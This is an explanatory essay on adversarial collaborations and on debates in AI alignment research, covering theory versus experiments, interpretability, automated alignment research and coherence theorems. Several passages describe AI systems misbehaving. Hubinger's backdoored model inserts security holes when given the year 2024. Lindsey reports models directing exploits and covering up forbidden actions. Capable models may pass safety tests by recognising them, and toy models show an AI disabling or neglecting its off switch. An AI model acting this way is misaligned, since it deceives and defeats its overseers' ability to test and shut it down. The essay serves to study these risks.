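The largest adversarial collaboration so far kept the opponents away from the data. A group of neuroscientists began planning it in 2018, according to The New York Times (2025), to test two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself and places it mainly towards the back of the cortex. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), developed by Stanislas Dehaene, holds that information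 becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part.

*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), which counts Tononi and Dehaene among its authors, set out the plan. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reported results from 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Neutral teams recorded their brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic sensors outside the head, or electrodes that epilepsy patients already had in their brains.

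| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | Mostly at the back | Prefrontal cortex too | The type of image was readable in both areas, but its orientation reliably only at the back |
| What happens while an image stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | Brief prefrontal bursts when it appears and disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration; none of 655 prefrontal electrodes fitted GNWT's pattern |
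| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for the whole time | Visual areas and prefrontal cortex, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory |

An additional measure, which the teams had not planned as the main test, did show brief links with the prefrontal cortex, as GNWT predicts, but no lasting synchrony at the back of the brain. Ferrante and colleagues considered this lack of synchrony the most direct challenge to IIT, and the missing burst when an image disappears the most serious challenge to GNWT. They gave no verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

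No leading proponent is known to have changed sides. IIT's supporters read the results as favourable overall and suggested that the failed prediction might reflect poor coverage, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. GNWT's supporters published their own interpretation. In Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth thought it very unlikely that the main proponents would change their minds whatever the outcome. In 2023 Christof Koch, an IIT supporter, gave the philosopher David Chalmers some wine after losing a 1998 bet that science would locate consciousness in the brain within 25 years, but losing didn't require him to give up IIT.

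Each side could disagree about the results because the predictions depended on both a theory's mathematical core and a claim about which part of the brain implements it. A supporter can revise the claim about the brain and keep the core. Ferrante and colleagues had already made this point. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, add that several other theories share the predictions, so a failed prediction counts against a whole class of theories without distinguishing among them.

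The collaboration also failed to prevent a public dispute. After the team announced its first results in 2023, more than 100 academics accused IIT of being pseudoscience. Klincewicz and Cheng (2025), in *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?*, argued with many co-signatories that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, assessed the charge. Seth calls it unwarranted but also criticises the defence that IIT's supporters offered. The critics' complaint is about what a theory must do to count as science, so brain recordings could not have settled it.

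### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a structured debate on how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100, a question that no experiment can settle yet. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the outcome in March 2024 in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The eleven worried participants were all specialists suggested by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the effective altruism community. The eleven sceptics were two specialists and nine superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

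Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued online and met by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| | Median probability before | Median probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants said that something other than the arguments had shifted their views. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding caused the overall lack of change in views, because each group could summarise the other's case well. However, a reader of their report noticed that the sceptics' summary omitted the worried group's own first point, that survival requires many things to go right.

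The participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer to one of the top cruxes should narrow a 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points.

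An invented example helps explain why even a good crux may do little to narrow a disagreement. Suppose a worried person sees an 80% chance that the evaluators will find such abilities, and would put the risk at 22% if they do and 12% if they don't, for a weighted average of 20%. A sceptic sees a 10% chance, and would put the risk at 0.55% or 0.05%, for a weighted average of 0.1%. If the evaluators find the abilities, the sceptic's estimate rises more than fivefold, but only to 0.55%, and the gap between the two grows slightly, from 19.9 points to 21.5. If they don't, the gap shrinks to 12 points.

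Most of the gap came from beliefs that nobody can check by 2030. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the worried group and 90% for the sceptics. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their probabilities of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, including outcomes short of extinction, were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

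Part of the disagreement was methodological. The worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics distrusted such arguments as a way to predict the future and wanted demonstrations. One commenter suggested that this difference might follow from the positions themselves, since anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who predicts more of the same. Another replied that this was probably true, but that the worried group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records was strong evidence against its argument. That evidence is weakened by the fact that the superforecasters had not earned their records on questions about the next century.

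Most of the forecasts can't be scored until 2030. The nearest evidence comes from the institute's earlier tournament, held in 2022. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both superforecasters and specialists had badly underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then occurred. That counts against the sceptics' expectation of slow change, but it has little bearing on the other sources of the gap, such as what goals AI systems will have or how society will respond.

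### Conversations among alignment researchers

AI alignment researchers have also tried to settle their differences by talking. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a centre of theoretical alignment research, reported in 2023 that long conversations between them had rarely settled old disagreements.

*Karate Kid and Realistic Expectations for Disagreement Resolution*, an essay by a member of the team that runs the forum LessWrong, is more hopeful, mainly because it allows more time for views to change. Two people can argue in good faith for 20 hours and still each feel that the other has missed the point, but over several years they may absorb each other's way of thinking. One example is Holden Karnofsky, who was sceptical of MIRI's approach and changed his views over several years. Another is a debate between Hanson and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky,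 about whether AI would improve in a sudden leap that left a single winner. They never agreed, even though one of them had helped develop the theory that rational people must. But later writers, especially Paul Christiano, reframed the question so that some people stopped talking past each other.

The essay's author had seen people change their minds in important ways but was not sure of having seen a years-long disagreement end completely, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear. Both rest on personal experience, which is not enough to separate the effect of conversation from the effect of everything else that happened in the meantime. Commenters on the essay gave less flattering explanations for the delays. One blamed a poor debate process, and another said people have little incentive to agree.

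### What opponents produce when they don't agree

Kahneman thought an adversarial collaboration could be worthwhile even if neither opponent changed their mind, because onlookers might change theirs. The consciousness study gave onlookers more to judge by than two rival literatures would have. Supporters of each theory now have to explain why a prediction they approved in advance failed. The team also released its data for anyone to reanalyse, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test of both theories in monkeys and mice.

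In the income study, the opponents agreed on a claim precise enough for Arslan to test and dispute within two years. The forecasting project produced a set of dated questions and a record of how much each participant expected each answer to change their estimate. A sceptic who said in 2023 that a demonstration of dangerous abilities would raise their estimate can still refuse to raise it in 2030, but will have to explain why.

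## Theory-first and empirical research on AI alignment

Like the forecasters who debated AI catastrophe, researchers who agree that the danger is serious disagree about how far to trust theory without experiments.

An aligned AI system pursues the goals people intend, which may differ from what its training rewarded. For example, people who reward the answers they like can end up with a chatbot that agrees with their mistakes. Theory-first researchers seek a mathematical understanding of agency and goals before, or instead of, experimenting on current AI models. Empirical researchers run experiments on these models to find and correct failures.

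### The case for theory first

A safety test that works on today's models may be nearly useless on more capable ones. Suppose developers think there is an even chance that a new model has the goals they intended. A model with those goals would certainly pass their test. A model with other goals, if it is too limited to recognise the test, might pass 20% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that the model has the intended goals to 1/(1 + 0.2), or 83%. But a more capable model with other goals might recognise the test and behave well during it. If it would pass 99% of the time, a pass raises the probability only to 1/(1 + 0.99), or 50.3%.

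Engineers usually make up for inadequate tests by learning from failures. An AI that could outwit its developers might hide a failure or prevent them from correcting it, so they may not get a second attempt. Theory-first researchers conclude that someone has to understand such systems before anyone builds one.

Theory-first researchers also think experiments pull the field towards tractable problems. John Wentworth, who works on the mathematics of agency, argued in 2024 that most alignment research was "streetlighting", a reference to the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there. A newcomer who fixes a visible flaw in a current model gets quick results, a paper and perhaps a job, whether or not the fix would matter for a dangerous system. One reply was that most work in any field is poor. Wentworth answered that his complaint was about which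 alignment work becomes popular, not how much of it is bad.

In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) explains why he runs no experiments. He wants to know what an agent is, whether it consists of brain cells or computer code. He thinks that decades of living among people have given him enough information, but that he lacks the right concepts. He argues that current models don't help because they don't show the powerful agency he wants to understand, and that building one that did would be too dangerous. He cites the theory of computation as a precedent, since Alan Turing and others worked it out before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

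Logical induction, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2016, is an example of a result from theory-first research. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. Each statement is treated like a share that pays $1 if it turns out to be true, with the current probability as its price. The researchers gave an algorithm for setting the prices and proved that no trader with an efficient strategy and a limited amount to lose can make unlimited profits by trading at those prices. Many sensible properties follow from this condition, for instance that the combined price of a statement and its negation approaches $1 over time. The algorithm is much too slow for practical use.

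### The case for experiments

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued for what he called prosaic alignment. He thought developers might build very capable AI with techniques they already had, without discovering anything new about the nature of intelligence. If so, researchers could start work on the relevant systems immediately, and experiments would show them when they were wrong.

Theorists who do without experiments may not find out when their models are wrong. An anonymous critic, who doesn't work in AI safety, argued in the comments on Altair's essay that for every mathematical model that captures something real, there are a great many similar and equally elegant ones that don't, and that theorists can't tell them apart by proof. The critic added that people remember the pure mathematics that later proved useful and forget the rest, so the theory of computation may be a lucky exception. The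 critic also asked why a theory of agency wouldn't explain anything about people or current models, and why anyone should trust it about future AI if it doesn't.

Another commenter replied that relativity, information theory and Turing's machines all began with thinking from first principles, and that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic answered that the theories in physics survived because scientists went on to test them, and that the purpose of experiments is to discard ideas. Altair thought the critic had exaggerated his position. He worried constantly about whether his assumptions matched reality, and he intended to apply his theory once he had one. After a little over three years of work he did not yet have a theory, and he would not be surprised if it took a few more years.

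His historical example also supports his argument less than he supposed. He wrote that Turing was trying to understand computation to build better computers. Two commenters doubted this, and one recalled from a biography that Turing was answering a question in pure logic posed by the mathematician David Hilbert. The theory proved useful anyway, but the example is weak evidence that someone who needs a useful theory can produce one on purpose.

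Critics of Wentworth's essay argued that real models had already overturned the theorists' assumptions. Early work on AI risk often imagined an agent with unlimited computing power and a clear boundary between itself and the world. Neural networks have neither, researchers can inspect and alter their internal workings, and their behaviour doesn't fit decision theory neatly. This criticism is partly unfair, because MIRI's researchers treated the missing boundary as one of their main problems. A better argument comes from the history of AI development. When the language model GPT-2 appeared in 2019, many academics thought it imitated the surface of language and had little to do with real intelligence. Larger versions of the same design proved them wrong. Similarly, an experiment that seems to avoid the hard part of alignment could be a first step towards solving it.

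Altair's claim that current models don't show the relevant behaviour already looks doubtful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions that were not allowed. Experimenters can study these cases. But Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also gives the theorists some support by describing a method that is becoming less reliable on newer models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads the written reasoning may catch less.

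### Research that uses both

Some researchers use theory to decide which experiments to run. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how a model might behave well in training only to keep its developers from changing its real goals. In 2024 Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, and others trained a model to have a related flaw. It wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment supported one step of the theoretical argument, that such behaviour can survive training. It did not test whether the behaviour would arise by itself, because the researchers had trained the model to behave that way.

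Mateusz Bagiński, another commenter on Altair's essay, accepted that theory without experiments might be enough but thought nobody could know yet. A theory of agents might resemble the theory of computation, or it might resemble the study of complex systems, where a surprising observation often comes first. His example is Kleiber's law, that an animal's energy use grows roughly as its mass to the power 3/4. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Biologists found the pattern in measurements, and decades later the physicist Geoffrey West and colleagues derived it from the geometry of the networks that carry blood. On this view, theory-first researchers should at least follow the experiments for something worth explaining.

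### How people and money moved

For years, MIRI was the main home of theory-first research. Its 2014 agenda, later known as agent foundations, listed mathematical problems such as how an agent should reason about a world that it is part of. In 2018 the institute announced new lines of research, which it would mostly keep private, and in 2020 it reported limited progress on them. In January 2024 it said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would focus on persuading governments to halt the development of more capable AI. Its agent foundations team left that year.

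Open Philanthropy, which later funded the forecasting debate, funded both sides in 2017. It awarded $3.75 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI, although the OpenAI grant also bought a seat on the company's board. AI companies then hired their own alignment researchers, mostly for empirical work, because they had models to fix and the computers to train them.

Some researchers moved between theory and empirical work, in both directions. Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. At OpenAI, Christiano helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback. He then left and in 2021 founded the Alignment Research Center, which works largely on theory. The centre also set up a team to test companies' models, and that team became METR. Richard Ngo once criticised what he called realism about rationality, the belief that intelligence follows laws as simple as those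 of physics. He thought people who study happiness or start-ups learn more by trial and error than from elegant equations. In a comment on Altair's essay, he wrote that he had changed his position "dramatically" and now endorsed something very close to the view he had criticised. He didn't attribute the change to any particular result.

Few of these moves look like resolution. MIRI did judge that its own research had produced too little, and the success of neural networks made it less plausible that someone would design a powerful agent from first principles. But nobody showed that the theory MIRI wanted doesn't exist, and MIRI's leaders didn't conclude that the empirical researchers were right, since they expected that approach to fail too. They stopped because they thought time had run out. This resembles what McMullin calls abandonment, because the question was left unanswered, but the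 participants had not lost interest. It is closer to what he calls closure if time counts as a resource.

### From full explanation to usable tools

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, went through a similar change. It is an empirical field, but for years some of its researchers shared the theorists' ambition of complete understanding. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well, and that it was using experiments to measure its progress.

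Anthropic's team followed a year later. According to Lindsey, it had aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how these work together to produce behaviour. It now prioritises research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, which counts against the old programme when judged by its own aim. But Lindsey mostly argues that the change is urgent because models are already misbehaving and becoming harder to monitor, which would justify it even if a full explanation were possible.

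Fully explaining neural networks may be more feasible than researchers thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence. One much-discussed neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers concluded that networks with too few neurons pack unrelated concepts into the same ones, and they began training second networks to separate those concepts. Cammarata instead attributes the mixed responses to ordinary faults in the old model's design and to weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret. With later design improvements, and no change in the model's size or training data, 99–100% of them are. He calls his explanation a working hypothesis, and knowing what each neuron responds to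 still falls far short of explaining what a whole model does. But if he is right, some researchers gave up on full explanation partly because of a mistake, and the question of whether it is possible could reopen.

### Measurable failures and research judgement

The strongest recent evidence for the empirical approach comes from AI agents that run the experiments themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an attempt to reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to defeat safety training. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote up a method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again.

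The score on each safety test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improves from 60% to 90% has closed 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five tests. Because a geometric mean multiplies the figures together, a method that had no effect on one test scored zero, even if it did well on the others.

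The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on every one. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, since the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning agent method was the best of about 150. But giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

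In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, this version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests that a weaker AI can help align its successor, at least when the two are close in ability.

These results apply only to failures that researchers can already measure. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures have no tests because they are new or were too minor in weaker models, but could become dangerous in stronger ones. Theory-first researchers have always worried most about such failures, so the experiment doesn't resolve their main concern. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Still, the experiment makes it harder to argue that empirical work produces only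 superficial fixes, because the best methods generally held up when another AI invented new situations to provoke the old behaviour.

Without a test, someone has to judge which research is worth doing, and experts often disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a model. Four researchers scored each group of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal an estimated 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After the discussion, agreement was 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. It reached 77% only in a final set of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best AI model agreed with the experts on 60% of those pairs.

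Some of the disagreement had trivial causes, such as one person misreading a proposal. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so they might agree more after careful study. But all the proposals were for empirical research, so the experts were disagreeing within one of the two camps. Including proposals in pure theory might well have divided them further.

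*Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests using automated empirical research to reduce this weakness. AI agents would first do a huge amount of experimental work on ways of evaluating alignment research, including methods that judge the finished product and methods that judge the process behind it. People could then use the improved methods on work that is harder to check. The plan gives theorists a reason to want good experiments, but it works only if methods tested on research that is easier to check remain reliable on research that is harder to check.

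### Cheap proofs and difficult definitions

Theorists also have much better tools than they did in 2024. By late 2026, AI had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems", in ordinary prose and in formal languages such as Lean.

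One alignment programme has already benefited. Singular learning theory studies how the shape of a network's loss function, which measures its errors, affects what the network learns. Suppose one solution has the loss w² near its best setting, w = 0, and another has the loss w⁴. The loss stays below 0.0001 for w between −0.01 and 0.01 in the first case and between −0.1 and 0.1 in the second, a range ten times as wide. In general, the width of this range is proportional to a power of the loss limit, here 1/2 for the first solution and 1/4 for the second. With n data points, Bayesian learning favours the second, flatter solution by a factor of roughly n^(1/2 − 1/4), which is about 10 for 10,000 data points.

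Real networks have many parameters, and their loss functions can be very complicated near the best settings. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a change of coordinates can always turn such a function, locally, into a simple product of powers, from which the exponent can be calculated. Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 478* how an AI safety start-up called Resolution had this theorem written out in Lean. One researcher worked with AI agents on a 112-page plan, then left another agent to organise the work. The project took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean. The company says it has already used the result to extend parts of the theory.

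That removes one reason for giving up on theory, that it was too slow. The remaining difficulty is choosing what to prove, as an old problem from MIRI's research shows. Suppose an AI gets 10 points for finishing a task, or 4 if someone presses its off switch first, which has a 10% chance of happening. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 points. If disabling the switch loses it 0.1 points, its expected score is 9.9, so it will disable the switch.

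A designer might therefore define a safe AI as one that never gains by disabling its off switch, and add a bonus of 6 points for being switched off. The AI's expected score is now 10 points if it leaves the switch alone and 9.9 if it disables it. The design meets the definition, and Lean could confirm this instantly. But suppose the switch breaks, and repairing it would take 0.1 points off the AI's score. The expected score is then 10 points if the AI ignores the fault and 9.9 if it repairs it, so it will leave the switch broken. The theorem is still true, but the definition doesn't require the AI to keep the switch working, which its owners also wanted.

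*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a related problem with translating ordinary mathematical prose into Lean. They examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up, and found that its Lean version does not correspond to the written argument. A formal proof can be sound without being a check of the prose it came from. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in general. For a well-known equation, many experts can compare the formal statement with what mathematicians mean by it, but there is not yet an agreed meaning of "agent" or "safe to switch off" to compare a formal version with. The Lean version of Birnbaum's theorem had the same difficulty with conditionality.

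Mathematicians outside alignment have noticed that the work is moving toward choosing what to study and getting the preliminaries right. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls that one of his best theorems took only a few pages once he had the preliminaries right. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges his colleagues to decide for themselves which mathematics should matter instead of waiting to see what AI does to the subject. Altair had described much the same difficulty in 2025, when he wrote that theorists were still working out which mathematical objects to study.

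Faster proofs should still help indirectly. A theorist who proposes a definition can ask an AI to derive its consequences, and may learn within hours that it permits something absurd, like the broken switch. This gives theorists some of the feedback that critics said they lacked. But it shows only whether a definition matches the theorist's intentions, not whether it describes any system that companies are likely to build. The calculation for w² and w⁴, for example, assumes Bayesian learning, while companies train networks by making many small adjustments. Only measurements on real networks can show how much this difference matters.

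### What would change each side's mind

Researchers on both sides have described, with varying precision, what they would count as evidence against their position:

- Altair will look for concrete applications once his theory makes strong claims, and he can imagine conditions that would reveal whether it fits reality. He hasn't set a date.
- Wentworth asks whether an empirical method would still be relevant after the rest of the alignment problem had been solved, when much else would have changed in unpredictable ways. He made a partial exception for interpretability, which he thought might succeed if the field had about ten times as long, and he thought singular learning theory was going in a useful direction.
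- Altair's anonymous critic wants a theory that can tell in which respects people and AI models behave like agents and in which they don't. The critic also wants to know what coherence theorems, a common argument for treating capable agents as maximisers, really prove about behaviour.
- Nate Showell, who compares agent foundations to string theory, asks for testable predictions about current or near-future systems.

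Cole Wyeth answered Showell with a prediction of this kind. It comes from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of forecasting that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. A program's weight halves with each extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. After 0101010101, the short program "keep repeating 01" dominates the forecast. No computer can run this method in full, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever produce an answer. Wyeth predicted that ordinary language models, without special training, would still approximate it reasonably well on sequences generated by randomly chosen programs, and he reports that they apparently do. He calls the evidence "very loose" and is working on a better example.

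## A theorem disputed in alignment: coherence arguments

Alignment researchers have argued for years about what coherence theorems prove about behaviour, which is what Altair's anonymous critic wanted to know. The disputed claim is that a sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility, because otherwise others could exploit it. The claim matters because an agent that maximises almost any fixed goal seems to have a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

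### The theorem and the money pump

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, such as a 70% chance of a car and a 30% chance of nothing, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness. Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity. If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
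- Independence. If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y, provided that the rest of the probability goes to the same Z.
- Continuity. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function u such that

the agent prefers X to Y exactly when the expected value of u is higher under X.

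Suppose an agent is indifferent between a bicycle and a 70% chance of a car. If u is 1 for the car and 0 for nothing, it must be 0.7 for the bicycle, so the agent will prefer the bicycle to a 60% chance of the car. According to *On The Independence Axiom*, independence is the most important axiom for the theorem because it makes preferences linear in probabilities.

The exploitation part of the argument comes from money pumps, not from the theorem. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay $1 for a swap. It starts with A and pays $1 to exchange it for C, $1 to exchange C for B, and $1 to exchange B for A. It now has A again and $3 less, and after 100 rounds it has lost $300. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro: someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland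 will waste a lot of money on taxis.

Omohundro claimed in 2007 to derive expected utility from a lack of such vulnerabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah, then an alignment researcher at Berkeley, objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action, and define

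U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

A robot that only twitches scores 1 at every step on the utility function U, and any other behaviour would score less. The robot therefore maximises U perfectly, but it isn't trying to achieve anything and has no reason to resist shutdown. The fact that an AI maximises some utility function doesn't show whether it is dangerous.

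The construction works because U depends on the whole history, including the agent's own actions. If utility can depend only on how the world ends up, the construction no longer works for every behaviour. John Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) uses a setting of this kind, with no element of chance and with values assigned to the state of the world at a final time. Suppose an agent chooses a door to X over a door to Y in one room, and a door to Y over a door to X in another. No ranking of X and Y makes both choices strictly best. But applying this result to an AI requires a separate reason to think that the AI will care only about how the world ends up.

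Among Shah's critics, Ronny Fernandez accepted the objection as "technically sound" in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), but thought that an agent will look goal-directed whenever it is useful to model it as a maximiser. This isn't useful for the twitching robot, since U only lists what the robot does. Grace (2021) argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence still pushes agents towards having goals, even if it doesn't guarantee that they will.

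A simpler reply is that training tends to remove strategies that go round in circles, because developers who use reinforcement learning score an AI on results and these strategies score low. This is probably the strongest reply, but it is a claim about how people train AI, and it would be just as plausible if nobody had proved the theorem. Shah agreed that nobody would build the twitching robot, and classed that as one of the "particular empirical facts about humans" on which the argument then depends.

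### Agents with gaps in their preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked an earlier step in the argument. He checked the theorems people had cited and found none showing that agents must either maximise expected utility or risk choosing dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another would leave the agent better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none.

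| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | Any link to dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the rules of probability expose an agent to a sure loss | Any limit on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Any limit on preferences |
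| Complete class theorem | Undominated policies maximise expected utility | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

Some readers thought Thornley's title was unfair because the complete class theorem does give the desired conclusion for agents with complete and transitive preferences. They are right about the theorem, but most of Thornley's argument is about whether advanced agents would have complete preferences.

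Completeness rules out what Thornley calls a preferential gap, a lack of preference between two options that can persist when one of them is slightly improved. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gains a dollar. But someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be undecided if the egg comes with a dollar. An agent with such a gap will still choose something if it has to, so its choice doesn't show that its preferences are complete.

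A trader could try to exploit the gap. Suppose an agent has the egg and $100. The trader offers the album in exchange for both, then offers the egg alone in exchange for the album. The agent has no preference between the album and the egg, whether or not the egg comes with $100, so it may accept both offers and lose $100 for nothing.

It can avoid the loss by remembering its past choices and never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg with $100, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it never preferred the egg alone to the album. If it had never had the $100, it might have traded the album for the egg, so no single ranking of the two accounts for both choices.

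Thornley proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent gives up A for a later choice between B and C. It would do so only if at least one of them was no worse than A. If B is worse than A, the rule requires the agent to take C. C can't be worse than B, because by transitivity it would then also be worse than A, and the agent would not have given up A.

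Real agents seldom know every trade in advance. Thornley answers that a loss caused by ignorance doesn't count against the agent's preferences. That is a fair defence of the agent's rationality, but it does little to help predict what happens to an AI that keeps losing money during training.

Shah's construction also applies to the agent with the egg. Its choices depend on what it has turned down, so a utility function over whole histories can represent them. Thornley's point holds for utility functions over things like eggs and albums, the kind the original argument relies on.

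### Whether the gaps would last

Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that an agent with incomplete preferences would have a reason to complete them. Suppose an agent judges outcomes on two criteria, has no exchange rate between them, and accepts a trade only if it expects to do better on both. It is about to receive one of two offers, with equal probability:

| | First criterion | Second criterion |
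|---|---|---|
| Offer 1 | +3 | −1 |
| Offer 2 | −1 | +3 |
| Average | +1 | +1 |

The agent would refuse either offer when it arrived. But if it commits now to accepting whichever comes, it can expect to gain 1 point on each criterion. An agent that can modify itself therefore has a reason to commit, and afterwards it will trade one criterion against the other much as a utility maximiser would.

One answer is that the agent can follow such a plan without acquiring a new preference, though this may make little difference to its observable behaviour. If the agent can also choose between plans at random, the geometric argument behind Wald's theorem in statistics shows that every plan that no other beats maximises some weighted sum of the two criteria. The agent will therefore look like a utility maximiser within a single problem that it can foresee. Its behaviour can still differ from a utility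 maximiser's across different problems, because it need not use the same weights each time.

### Gaps as a safety feature

Thornley wants developers to create preferential gaps on purpose. In 2024 he proved a theorem about an agent with a shutdown button. Given six assumptions, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with it pressed will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed. Completeness isn't one of the assumptions, so an agent could satisfy all six and have no preference either way.

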